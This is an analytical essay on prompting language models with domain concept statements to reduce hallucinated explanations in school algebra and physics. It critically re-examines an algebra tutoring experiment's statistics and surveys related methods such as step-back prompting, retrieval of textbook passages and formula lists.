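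A broader comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 detectors that rate whole responses from small open models. Detectors that use a model's hidden states often scored highest, but no type was best everywhere. On school mathematics with the model Qwen3-14B, one of the best detectors compared the wording of several answers to the same question. It gave a wrong response a higher risk score than a right one 82.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best hidden-state detector reached 82.0%. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses right or wrong, so these figures measure agreement with another automatic judge.

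A pupil can do something similar by asking a chatbot the same question several times and checking whether the answers differ. This can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. On two of the 20 mechanics questions that Deutsch and Oca tried, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts.

### When a substitute is good enough

If a student points out two lines that contradict each other, or a number that the explanation has changed from the question, nobody needs an expert to confirm that something is wrong. A student's acceptance of an explanation is much weaker evidence that it is sound, unless the student could have solved the problem without help. Asking students whether explanations are sound is therefore a reasonable way to collect reports of errors, but a poor way to estimate how many explanations are hallucinated.

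An automatic judge can replace an expert for much of the routine marking when the problem has a definite answer and an expert has already checked the reference solution. Researchers should still have experts mark a sample and compare the experts' verdicts with the judge's, step by step. The judge is least reliable when the reference solution is missing or doubtful, or when the dispute is about whether a reason is good enough.

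Proofs in research mathematics still need expert checking. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two specialists refereed each of 39 solutions that AI systems wrote for ten research problems. The referees repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions cited "standard arguments" without giving them, or papers that did not contain the claimed result. A judge that averages its marks over the steps would give 0.9 to a proof with nine careful routine steps and no support for the tenth, on which the theorem depends.

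## Adding domain concept statements: the algebra experiment

Pupils rarely notice an invented rule in an explanation, and automatic judges can miss it too, so it is better to keep the model from writing one. One easy way to try this is to put the right rules and definitions in the prompt. A teacher can write such domain concept statements without programming.

Shahriar and colleagues tested the idea in a December 2023 preprint, revised twice in January 2024. They called the statements "assertions" and reported that adding them raised the accuracy of GPT-3's explanations by 15%. The paper's percentages don't apply to current models. But teachers judged the explanations, and the paper includes its prompts, some of the outputs and most of its statistics, so readers can check how well the evidence supports the claim.

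### A prompt built from GPT-3's mistakes

Shahriar and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to write explanations for a program in which middle-school pupils learn algebra by teaching a virtual student. When a pupil justifies a step vaguely, the virtual student should ask a follow-up question. To find a good question, the program needs a good explanation to compare with the pupil's.

The prompt cast GPT-3 as an accomplished middle-school student and asked for an explanation in four sentences. The table lists its eight demonstrations, with each explanation shortened to its main reason:

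| Equation | Step | Label | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| j - 6 = -9 | add 6 | correct | +6 is the opposite of -6 |
| x + 10 = 18 | subtract 18 | incorrect | 18 is not attached to x, so subtract 10 |
| -2y = 8 | divide by 2 | incorrect | the coefficient of y is -2, not 2 |
| 8v = 16 | divide by 8 | correct | division is the opposite of multiplication |
| 9 - 2z = 6 | subtract 9 | correct | -9 is the opposite of +9 |
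| 3z = 9 - z | add z | correct | this leaves one variable term |
| 2x = 8x + 10 | divide by 2 | incorrect | dividing has to wait until one variable term is left |
| 11u + 10 = 12u + 17 | subtract 11u | correct | this leaves one variable term, on the right |

Shahriar and colleagues call this the traditional few-shot prompt, and it served as their baseline. They wanted all the demonstrations to follow one pattern, because earlier research had suggested that models rely on such patterns. They expected definitions and general rules to disrupt the pattern, so they put these in a separate list after the demonstrations.

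Shahriar and colleagues built the list of domain concept statements by correcting errors one at a time. For the equation 7/3 = v + 2/3 and the incorrect step "add 5/3", GPT-3 first explained that one cannot add a fraction directly to a variable and must multiply by 3 instead. The reason is false, since v + 2/3 is a variable with a fraction added to it. Multiplying by 3 is allowed, but it gives 7 = 3v + 2, which doesn't isolate v. They then added a statement that one can add or subtract a fraction directly if it is related to the variable term. With this statement, GPT-3 correctly explained that 2/3 is added to v and the opposite of +2/3 is -2/3, so one must subtract 2/3.

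They continued in this way until they had eight statements, here in paraphrase:

1. A variable term has a letter attached to a number.
2. The number attached to the variable is the coefficient.
3. A fraction can be added or subtracted directly if it is related to the variable term.
4. Divide if one side has the equation's only variable term and the other side has one constant.
5. Don't divide while the equation has more than one variable term.
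6. With two variable terms and one constant, remove the variable term from the side that has more terms.
7. Adding a positive term is the same as subtracting its negative.
8. Subtracting a positive term is the same as adding its negative.

An introductory line instructed GPT-3 to assert these facts, and a closing line warned that it would be "heavily penalized" for contradicting them. Nothing could enforce this penalty, so the warning could affect the output only as part of the text that GPT-3 continued.

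Several of the statements are loosely worded for a list meant to prevent false explanations. The first implies that the j in j - 6 = -9 is not a variable term, because it has no number written next to it. The third puts a condition on adding fractions that algebra doesn't have. Statements 4 to 6 are instructions to GPT-3 about which step to recommend rather than descriptions of concepts, and the ban on dividing is a classroom convention that is false as a rule of algebra.

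The baseline also contained concept statements. Its demonstration for -2y = 8 ended with a definition of "coefficient", and its demonstration for 2x = 8x + 10 contained the rule about dividing, although the paper describes the demonstrations as leaving definitions out. GPT-3 repeated the definition in one of its baseline explanations. The experiment therefore compared a prompt that had two concept statements inside its demonstrations with one that also had eight in a separate list.

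### What the twelve teachers rated

After removing duplicates from the records of pupils' work, Shahriar and colleagues drew 62 test inputs at random and had GPT-3 explain each one with both prompts. They emailed a survey to 47 teachers, and 12 completed it within ten days. All of them were teaching middle-school mathematics and had taught linear equations for at least three years. The teachers read a one-page description of a good explanation and passed a short quiz on two examples before starting.

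Each teacher then rated 20 explanations, ten from each prompt, and never saw both explanations of the same input. A technical fault had replaced the equations in two inputs with an error message, which left 60.

To hide which prompt had produced an explanation, the survey presented each one as the work of a student who was arguing with a virtual agent about the step. This is a sensible way to conceal the prompts. It may have made the teachers more forgiving than they would be with a textbook or a chatbot, but it should have affected both prompts equally. The teachers gave each explanation a score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on five statements:

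- The explainer can simplify the equation with the optimal step.
- The explanation is logically correct.
- It is relevant to the input.
- It mentions the concepts needed to make sense of the step.
- It uses them with genuine comprehension.

Twelve teachers rating 20 explanations each should have produced 240 sets of ratings, but the paper's charts show only 189 (100 for the baseline and 89 for the new prompt). The two faulty inputs can account for only a few of the missing 51, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. Since there were 120 explanations to rate, many may have had only one rater. When an explanation had several, the researchers combined their ratings, but they don't report how closely the teachers agreed.

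### Accuracy or classroom convention?

The researchers measured hallucination as the share of explanations that were not "accurate". An explanation counted as accurate only if its ratings amounted to "agree" or "strongly agree" on both of the first two statements, about the optimal step and logical correctness. Teachers in the pilot study had tended to accept explanations that supported a less efficient step, so the researchers then added the statement about the optimal step to make such explanations fail.

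Shahriar and colleagues describe the rule as purposely strict, to catch the slightest inaccuracy, but it also measures something other than hallucination. Suppose the recommended step in an explanation is to divide both sides of 2x + 12 = -x by 2, the division is done correctly, and the explanation includes the true statement that this makes the numbers smaller. A teacher could agree that the explanation is logically correct but disagree that the step is optimal. The explanation would then count as inaccurate, although nothing in it is false, incoherent or unsupported.

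The rule can also miss a hallucination. An explanation might recommend the best step but justify it by claiming that one *cannot* divide, which is false in algebra. If the teacher uses the same convention in class, they will probably rate the explanation as logically correct and optimal, and the paper will count it as free of hallucination.

The rating for logical correctness alone is closer to the working definition of a hallucinated explanation. The paper reports the average of this rating for each prompt, but not how many explanations failed on logical correctness and how many failed only because of the step they recommended, so readers cannot tell how much of the measured inaccuracy was hallucination and how much was departure from the convention.

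This matters for the comparison because three of the eight concept statements specify which step GPT-3 should choose. A prompt that states the convention should score higher on a measure that gives credit for following it, even if the resulting explanations contain just as many false claims.

### 52% against 67%

By the accuracy rule, 52% of the baseline explanations were accurate, compared with 67% of those written with the concept statements (p = 0.09). If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 9% of such experiments. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%, so the results section describes the effect as weak.

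Other parts of the paper describe the results less carefully. The list of contributions says that the method "significantly reduced hallucination", and the conclusion claims significant improvements in accuracy and overall quality, although the p-value for overall quality was 0.07. A project page by the first author, *Generating Educational Explanations using Assertion-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, also reports 15% fewer hallucinations and significantly higher quality ratings, without mentioning that the accuracy result missed the usual threshold for significance.

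The averages for the five statements show a similar picture:

| Teachers' rating (1 to 5) | Baseline | With concept statements | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal step | 3.48 | 4.03 | below 0.05 |
| Logically correct | 3.67 | 4.07 | 0.12 |
| Relevant | 3.46 | 3.99 | below 0.05 |
| Mentions the concepts | 3.57 | 4.08 | below 0.05 |
| Genuine comprehension | 3.46 | 3.93 | 0.07 |

Every average rating rose, with the largest rise for the optimal step. Logical correctness, the rating most relevant to hallucination, rose the least, and the evidence for its rise is the weakest. Explanations also mentioned more concepts, which is not surprising because the prompt contained a list of them and an instruction to assert them.

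The three significant results are fragile. Their p-values, calculated from the paper's test statistics, are all about 0.04. Running five tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction (Bonferroni's) would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which none of the three meets. That correction is probably too strict here, because the same teachers gave all five ratings and the ratings are likely to be correlated. For the same reason, the rise in all five averages is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

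The paper doesn't give a margin of error for the 15-point difference, but one can calculate it. The percentages correspond to 31 and 40 accurate explanations out of 60, and these counts reproduce the paper's test statistic of 2.81. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.517 × 0.483/60 + 0.667 × 0.333/60) ≈ 0.089

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about -2 to +32 percentage points. The concept statements may therefore have made no difference or even slightly lowered accuracy, but they may also have doubled the reported gain. The best single estimate is still 15 points. In relative terms that is a large improvement, because inaccurate explanations fell from 29 to 20, or by nearly a third.

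The experiment was too small to settle the question. If the true difference is 15 points, a study needs about 167 explanations per prompt to have an 80% chance of a significant result. This experiment had 60 per prompt, which gave it a chance of a little under 40%. Its nonsignificant result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the method works.

A paired test might have been more sensitive. GPT-3 explained the same 60 inputs with both prompts, but the researchers analysed the results as if they came from separate sets of inputs. A paired test would look only at inputs for which one explanation was accurate and the other was not. Among these, the new prompt must have given the accurate explanation nine more times than the other prompt did. In an exact test, that difference would be significant if there were at most 17 such inputs, for example 13 favouring the new prompt and 4 favouring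 the other. If the two prompts succeeded independently of each other, one would expect about 30. The paper doesn't report the number.

Shahriar and colleagues also argue that a 15-point gain from prompting, without any retraining, is highly significant for education. By "significant" they mean important. A teacher might well agree that such a gain would be worth having, but that doesn't mean the experiment has established that the gain is real.

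### Did the hardest inputs gain most?

Shahriar and colleagues combined accuracy and the last three ratings into a quality score. They labeled inputs whose baseline explanations scored above the median "low complexity" and the rest "high complexity". With the concept statements, the average score rose from 1.78 to 3.37 for high-complexity inputs and fell from 4.76 to 4.26 for low-complexity ones. The difference between these changes was significant at p < 0.001, the paper's strongest statistical result.

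The averages of 4.76 and 4.26 are impossible under the paper's stated formula, which averages an accuracy score of 0 or 1 with three ratings of up to 5 and so can't give more than 4. If an accurate explanation earned 5 points instead of 1, the maximum would be 5. This scoring also gives the reported overall average of 3.83 for the new prompt and comes close to the baseline's 3.32.

The bigger problem is that the researchers used the baseline's scores both to decide which inputs were hard and as the starting point for measuring improvement. Any score depends partly on luck, since GPT-3 may have written an unusually bad explanation that time, or a strict teacher may have rated it. Unlucky inputs are more likely to end up in the hard group, and their scores will probably rise next time even with the same prompt. Scores for easy inputs will tend to fall for the opposite reason.

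This effect is called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are, while short parents have taller ones. It also warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, the effect is easily mistaken for the benefit of a programme. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* notes that medical researchers meet the same problem when they analyse subgroups defined by a cut-off value. The algebra experiment used the median as its cut-off.

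Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3 had written a second explanation of every input with the *baseline* prompt and that other teachers had rated it. If the correlation between the first and second scores were 0.3, each group would keep only 30% of its distance from the overall average of 3.32. The hard inputs would rise to 2.86 and the easy ones would fall to 3.75, with no concept statements involved. The new prompt's overall average was 0.51 points higher than the baseline's. Adding this to both groups gives the reported results:

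| Inputs | Baseline, as reported | Imagined second run of baseline | Second run plus 0.51 | New prompt, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.78 | 2.86 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Easy | 4.76 | 3.75 | 4.26 | 4.26 |

So the reported pattern is what we would expect if the statements helped hard and easy inputs equally and the scores were noisy. The exact match doesn't prove this, because 0.3 is the correlation that makes the numbers fit. If the true correlation were 0.8, a second run of the baseline would give about 2.09 and 4.47, and most of the hard inputs' extra gain would be real. Nobody measured the correlation. A low value is plausible, since each score came from a single GPT-3 output and often from a single teacher, but at 0.3 the scores would be a poor measure of which inputs are hard.

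The very small p-value doesn't show that the effect is real, because the test assumes that the groups were defined independently of the scores. If all the scores had been random numbers, grouping by the first set would have produced an even stronger apparent effect. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warn of such false conclusions in social psychology, where researchers often have people rate the same things twice.

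*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Across two pairs of language models, accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell where it started high. Regression to the mean can explain this, but not why one pair got worse in physics and the other in law. Showing that concept statements help hard inputs most would likewise require a pattern that regression alone can't produce.

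The researchers also divided the inputs into 13 "seen" and 47 "unseen" ones. An input was seen if it matched a demonstration in its type of equation, type of step and label. This is better than dividing inputs by their baseline scores, because luck in the ratings can't move an input from one group to the other. The researchers expected the concept statements to help where the demonstrations gave no guidance. They report from a scatter plot that unseen inputs with poor baseline scores mostly improved, but this again selects inputs by their baseline scores. They also report that seen inputs improved "even more", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the statements mainly fill gaps between the demonstrations. They didn't test either difference statistically.

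The fall from 4.76 to 4.26 led to one of the paper's two guidelines for writing prompts. Shahriar and colleagues suspected that some statements conflicted with patterns in the demonstrations, so they advise using the same terms for the same concepts in both. The advice is reasonable and easy to follow, but the fall is weak evidence for it because regression to the mean alone could have caused the fall.

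### Two variations on five chosen inputs

Shahriar and colleagues tried two variations, which they call ablations, to test whether any additional text would have helped as much as the concept statements. In the first, they added four demonstrations to the baseline's eight and left out the separate list of concept statements. In the second, they kept the original eight demonstrations and attached the relevant concept statements to their explanations.

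The researchers tried both variations on only five inputs, drawn at random from those where the new prompt had done well and the baseline badly. This selection favored the new prompt, and part of its lead was presumably luck. The test also couldn't show whether the variations do better on other inputs. The researchers compared the additional explanations themselves instead of having teachers rate them.

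By the researchers' count, the new prompt led GPT-3 to suggest the optimal step for three of the five inputs, the baseline for one, and the two variations for none. The printed explanations don't quite support this count. One input is the equation 6 + n = -2 - 4n with the correct step "subtract -2". With the new prompt, GPT-3 explained that this is the same as adding 2, which the researchers counted as a success. With the other three prompts, it also recommended adding 2, but it gave worse reasons, saying in two of the explanations that -2 is subtracted from n. If all four answers count as successes, the totals are three for the new prompt, two for the baseline and one for each variation.

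The researchers wrote the four extra demonstrations to match four of the test inputs. For the input "4v - 17 = -4v, divide by -4, incorrect", they added the demonstration "r + 2 = -4r, divide by -4, incorrect", which explained that one can divide only when a single variable term is left. GPT-3 still advised dividing by -4, "not just 4", again echoing the demonstration about -2y = 8. With the separate list of concept statements, it did not advise dividing. Here a general rule worked better than a nearly identical example, although this is a selected case, and a single output from each prompt can't show how often that happens.

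The second variation changed the style of the explanations. All five included a sentence beginning "Remember", followed by a general rule, whether or not the rule was relevant to the step. Shahriar and colleagues thought these additions seemed more like an attempt to sound sophisticated than to explain. GPT-3 had apparently learned from the demonstrations to include such a reminder. This fits their reason for keeping the rules separate and is a useful warning to anyone writing demonstrations, but it comes from only five examples.

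The new prompt didn't make GPT-3 follow all the statements, either. In 2x + 12 = -x, the left side has more terms, so the sixth statement requires removing 2x from the left, which gives 12 = -3x. GPT-3 added x to both sides instead, and it made the same kind of choice for 4v - 17 = -4v. Both steps are valid algebra, but they break a rule that the prompt told GPT-3 to follow under threat of a penalty. So in two of five examples chosen for their quality, GPT-3 followed the rule about dividing but did not follow the one about which term to remove. For 2x + 12 = -x, the baseline explanation did recommend the required step, but it gave a wrong reason.

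### What changed along with the statements

The main comparison can't show that the content of the concept statements caused the improvement, because the new prompt was also longer than the baseline, ordered GPT-3 to assert a list of facts, and ended by threatening a penalty. Any of these differences might have changed the explanations. Threats and similar instructions are a separate technique and would need a separate test.

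The ablations don't solve this problem. Attaching statements to the demonstrations added text, but it also moved the statements and, as far as the paper's description shows, left out the instruction to assert them and the penalty line. If the explanations got worse, any of these changes could be responsible. A more informative test would compare at least four prompts on new inputs: the baseline alone, the baseline with only the penalty line, with the concept statements but no penalty line, and with an equally long list of true but irrelevant facts, perhaps about geometry.

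The researchers wrote the new prompt's statements to prevent errors they had seen GPT-3 make, but they didn't revise the eight demonstrations in the same way. Part of the gain may therefore come from the debugging itself, not from putting the corrections into statements. The researchers also don't report whether the equations they used for debugging were separate from the test inputs. If the two overlapped, the 67% would be somewhat too high as an estimate for new equations.

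Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They chose the demonstrations somewhat arbitrarily, didn't look for the best number of them, and didn't vary their order, which is known to affect a model's output. They also doubt that writing statements by hand would be practical in fields with a great many facts, such as medicine. They suspect that even in school algebra, eight statements were too few to clearly improve the ratings for logical correctness or comprehension. That is possible, but the weaker results for these two ratings could also mean that GPT-3 repeated the right terms without using them any better.

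### Later work by the same group

No independent replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the nearest follow-up, *I am confused! How to differentiate between…?*, Shahriar and Matsuda (2024) put the method into the tutoring program it was meant for. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, a somewhat newer model, and kept the demonstrations, the concept statements and the penalty line.

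They give another example of a correction, for an equation of the form -4x = 6 + 3x. The model's original explanation was that dividing by 4 is wrong because the coefficient is -4, which is a poor reason because it suggests that the pupil should divide by -4 next. After they added the rule against dividing with two variable terms, its explanation was that the equation has two such terms and that dividing by -4 would make sense if the equation were -4x = 6. This is better than only saying that the pupil cannot divide, because it shows when the step becomes useful. The new list also included a rule about when to click the program's "problem is solved" button, which cannot be worked out from algebra.

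The concept statements didn't eliminate hallucinations here either. Shahriar and Matsuda don't report how many of the generated explanations were still wrong, but they say the wrong ones led the virtual student to ask unsuitable questions. They therefore added a step that limits the harm from wrong explanations but doesn't make them less common. The model compares the pupil's answer with the generated explanation, and if the two don't match, the virtual student asks nothing further.

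In their trial, nine pupils who received the new follow-up questions improved about as much on a test as 17 who had only been asked to explain more, and they taught the virtual student an average of 27 problems instead of 61. The result is promising for the questions, but it doesn't test the concept statements, because no group used the same system without them. *Beyond prior knowledge* (Shahriar, Ameen and colleagues, 2025) used the system again with 23 pupils, still with GPT-3.5-turbo. The pupils' average score on algebra concepts rose from 78% to 90%, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure the accuracy of the generated explanations.

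Repeating the experiment with a current model would probably give different numbers. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve research problems in theoretical physics, is unlikely to need a definition of "coefficient", so there would be far fewer errors to prevent. Detecting an improvement would also require a large sample. If 95% of explanations were already sound and the statements halved the remaining errors, a study would need about 900 explanations per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

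Statements about local conventions may stay useful for longer. Some teachers want pupils to collect the variable terms before dividing and others don't mind, and even a model that makes no algebra errors can't infer a particular teacher's preference from the algebra. If the prompt states this as the teacher's preference, and not as something one "cannot" do, the model can follow it without giving pupils a false rule.

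## Other ways of giving the model domain knowledge

In the algebra experiment, GPT-3 received the same eight statements with every equation. Other researchers have asked the model to state the relevant law itself, retrieved a textbook passage, or supplied a list of formulas. Most of them graded only final answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about hallucinated explanations. A model that starts from the right law is more likely to give a sound reason, but it can still give a false one.

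### Stating the law before solving

Suppose the temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume grows eightfold. PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023, answered that the pressure falls by a factor of 16. When it first had to write down the law involved, PV = nRT, it put 2T and 8V into the equation and correctly found that the pressure falls by a factor of 4.

*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes "step-back prompting", which uses two prompts. The first asks the model to name the concepts and principles needed for a problem, and includes a demonstration of how to do so. The second gives the model the problem again with the principles it wrote, and tells it to follow them to solve the problem step by step. The method adds no outside knowledge, so it can work only if the model has already learned the relevant principles.

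The test used multiple-choice questions in high-school physics and chemistry. The middle column below is for a simpler prompt that only tells the model to think step by step.

| Model and subject | Question only | Think step by step | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L, chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
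| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama2-70B, physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama2-70B, chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

Both models are outdated, but the difference between them is still useful. PaLM-2L gained a lot from stating the law first. GPT-4 got nearly all of its gain from reasoning step by step, and stating the law first added only 1.6 percentage points in physics, or about two of the 151 questions. Current reasoning models write out their steps without being told to, so they probably resemble GPT-4 more than PaLM-2L in this respect.

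Step-back prompting also introduced errors. In physics, it corrected 20.5% of PaLM-2L's answers and made 11.9% wrong that had been right, which correspond to 31 and 18 of the 151 questions. In over 90% of the cases where PaLM-2L still went wrong, it had stated suitable principles and made its mistake afterwards.

PaLM-2L scored 84.3% on primary-school word problems with step-back prompting and 84.4% when told to think step by step. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the principles in such problems, like addition and subtraction, are too simple to need stating. School algebra problems are more like these word problems than like problems that use the gas law.

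### A true law that misleads

One of PaLM-2L's failures shows how a correct statement can mislead the model. In the question, students drop a tennis ball from 6 metres and measure its speed at the bottom. The equations for constant acceleration predict a speed 20% higher than measured, and the model must choose the best explanation for the difference. The correct option is that the ball's acceleration varies with its velocity, because air resistance grows as the ball speeds up.

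One of the principles PaLM-2L listed was that free fall is motion with constant acceleration due to gravity. This is a correct definition, but the ball is not in free fall, since the 20% difference shows that air is slowing it down. Anyone who applies the definition to this ball will reject the correct option, in which the acceleration is not constant.

In its solution, PaLM-2L divided 6 metres by a falling time of 1.12 seconds and got 5.36 metres per second, which is the ball's average speed, not its final speed. The formula it had listed for final speed gives about 11 metres per second. It then correctly identified air resistance as the cause, but chose the wrong option, that the ball changes its shape while falling. The statement about free fall may or may not have contributed to this choice.

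The statement would be safer if it included its condition: a falling object accelerates at a constant rate *if air resistance is negligible*. The model might then check whether the condition holds.

A list of true statements can also mislead if it omits a relevant one. In another question, two spheres with charges of +5e and -6e touch, where e is the charge of a proton. PaLM-2L listed the conservation of charge and accepted +1.5e and -2.5e as a possible result, because the total is still -1e. It had not listed the rule that charge comes in whole multiples of e, which excludes this result.

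### Textbook passages for pupils' questions

A teacher could also add a relevant textbook passage to the model's prompt. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, tried this with GPT-3.5 on 51 questions that pupils had posted on an online mathematics board, such as "what is monomial". For each question, a program found the most similar section of an open prealgebra textbook. That section then went into the prompt of a chatbot acting as a tutor for a 13-year-old.

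The study compared three prompts. One had no textbook section. A "low guidance" prompt included the section and told the model that the section's examples and language might help, but only if they were relevant. A "high guidance" prompt told the model to refer to the section in its reply. Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them.

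People preferred the replies written with low guidance. The replies written with high guidance were the closest to the textbook, but people liked them no more than replies written without it.

It is less clear why people ranked the low-guidance replies highest. Raters did not find them significantly closer to the textbook than replies written without one. Levonian and colleagues thought the model might be using relevant sections and ignoring the rest, but a section's relevance did not predict how people ranked the replies. Only a third of the sections were even partly relevant, probably because many questions came from algebra and geometry courses that go beyond a prealgebra book. Prompting a model to refer to an irrelevant section can easily make its explanation irrelevant too.

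An earlier trial included a prompt that told the model to repeat the pupil's question and then copy the most relevant paragraph. The resulting replies scored highest on automatic measures of closeness to the text, even though they didn't adapt the passage to the pupil. A reply can therefore be faithful to its source without being a good explanation. The study didn't ask pupils which replies they preferred. It also didn't measure whether the replies were correct, so it doesn't show whether the textbook reduced hallucination.

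### Formula lists and checklists

College physics offers a better test of whether missing knowledge is the problem, because many of its problems need a specific formula. Pang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Reasoner*, collected 1,124 formulas from three textbooks and reduced them to 122, each with a description and definitions of its variables. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes the known quantities in the problem as lines of Python code, with units.
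2. It revises them using a checklist. Has it extracted every quantity and converted the units? Has it confused vectors with plain numbers?
3. It picks the relevant fields of physics, then the relevant formulas from the list, and adds them to the code as comments.
4. It completes the calculation in code.
5. It revises the code with another checklist, which covers the choice of formula, the constants and the unit of the answer, and a computer runs the result.

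For GPT-3.5, average accuracy on three sets of textbook problems rose from 21.5% with the best competing prompt to 29.1%. For GPT-4-turbo, it rose from 47.1% to 53.0%. Current models score far higher. A further test on 73 problems from one textbook measured the effect of adding the formulas first and then the two checklists. GPT-3.5 scored 28.8% with neither, 30.1% with the formulas (one more problem solved), and 38.4% with both (another six).

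About 79% of these problems needed a formula from the list, so the tiny gain suggests that GPT-3.5 mostly knew the formulas and misapplied them. For example, to find the electric field between two charged shells, one inside the other, GPT-3.5 used the correct formula with the charge of the outer shell, which contributes nothing there. The formulas may help more when the model also checks how it uses them, but Pang and colleagues did not test the checklists without the formulas.

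The checklists were short on purpose. Pang and colleagues found that too many instructions distracted the model, though they give no figures for this.

Their list also shows that supplied knowledge can contain errors. The printed entry for Kepler's third law, which relates the time of an orbit to its size, has "/ G * M" where the law requires division by both G and M. Python evaluates this from left to right, dividing by G but multiplying by M, so a planet would take longer to orbit a heavier star when it should take less time. A model relying on the list would copy this error, although one that had already learned the law might correct it.

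### Describing a procedure in words

A prompt can give the model a procedure to follow instead of a checklist of what to look for. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models with Explanatory Prompting*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes a test in which the prompt explained, in informal language, an algorithm that solves every problem of a given type. The task was to decide whether a series of flights connects two cities. Such an explanation could read: "List the cities you can reach directly, then the cities you can reach from those, and continue until you find the destination or run out of new cities."

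The hallucination rate was 1.8%, compared with 44.8% in earlier work. The earlier figure comes from a different experiment, so the wording may not account for all of the difference.

Linear equations can also be solved by a complete procedure, which is to collect the variable terms, move the constants and divide by the coefficient. Some of the statements in the algebra experiment were parts of this procedure. But the procedure only determines which step to take, so a model can follow it perfectly and still give the pupil a false explanation of why a step works, such as that both sides must grow.

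### Facts chosen by a stronger model

These older experiments don't show whether the models lacked knowledge or failed to use it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. A model solves a science question and writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 extracts general facts and definitions from that reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question. The researchers then put these statements before the question in the prompt of the model under test. They read the statements from 300 samples and found none that gave away part of an answer.

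The results below are for two small models from 2024 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | No statements | Statements from its own reasoning | Statements from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

A model's own statements made almost no difference, but those from the stronger model helped a great deal. Models with extra training in reasoning also benefited. One version of Qwen scored about 41% without DeepSeek-R1's statements and 54% with them.

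DeepSeek-R1 may have supplied facts that the small models lacked, or facts that they had but didn't use. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took a version of Qwen with further training on mathematics alone and extracted statements from its reasoning about science questions. The original Qwen answered 63.7% of another set of questions correctly with these statements, and 59.0% with its own. But when the researchers tested both versions directly on the facts in the retrained version's statements, the original got 82.5% right and the retrained version 81.5%. The original Qwen therefore already had most of the facts but had not included the useful ones in its own statements.

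Choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, so a prompt that includes statements selected for one question also gives the model a hint about how to approach it, even if they reveal none of the answer. Li and colleagues describe the gain from such high-quality statements as an upper bound. A fixed list for a whole algebra course gives no such hint, so the model still has to work out which statements apply.

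### How much of the gain comes from the domain?

Any sensible advice might improve a model's replies, even if it isn't about the subject. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with tutors' tacit knowledge, which experts use but struggle to put into words. GPT-4o was given 320 conversations in which a pupil in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. It then wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

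With these steps in its prompt, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 other conversations. GPT-4o was then given a different prompt and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Replies written with the steps scored an average of 0.72 points higher than replies written without guidance.

The researchers then replaced the extracted steps with two sets of tips on teaching writing, and the scores fell by 0.59 and 0.26 points. When they changed the tips' vocabulary to mathematical terms, for example replacing "writing" with "problem-solving", the gaps shrank to 0.39 and 0.21. Mathematical words alone therefore closed only about a third of the first gap and a fifth of the second.

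General tips on correcting students in any subject did as well overall as the extracted steps. The extracted steps scored higher only on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points over the two sets of general tips, so the gain from domain knowledge was in usefulness. One set of general tips produced more caring replies than the extracted steps did.

Even that part may have little to do with mathematical concepts. Cho and colleagues define a useful reply as one that leads pupils to find and correct their own mistakes instead of giving them the answer. In one conversation, a pupil says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. Without guidance, GPT-4o correctly replied that 6 × 9 is 54 and adding 2 gives 56, which left the pupil nothing to do. A guided reply asked the pupil to find 6 × 9 first and then add 2, so the guidance improved the teaching but did not fix a mathematical error.

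The extracted steps also came from conversations like those in the test, while the general tips came from college websites. This closer match to the task could explain the difference even if the mathematics contributed nothing. Because no rating measured correctness, the study gives no direct evidence about hallucination.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also wrote better replies when given extracted steps, but the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku did not. This suggests that a model must be capable enough to use the steps.

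### Rules that contradict remembered physics

All the knowledge described so far agreed, or was meant to agree, with what the models had learned in training. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, examined what happens when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read descriptions of worlds with different physical laws and had to work out the rules. Each model then rewrote its rules more precisely in a new session, and in another session used them to predict what would happen in new situations. The prompt for these predictions was similar to one with concept statements, except that the model had written the rules itself and they contradicted textbook physics.

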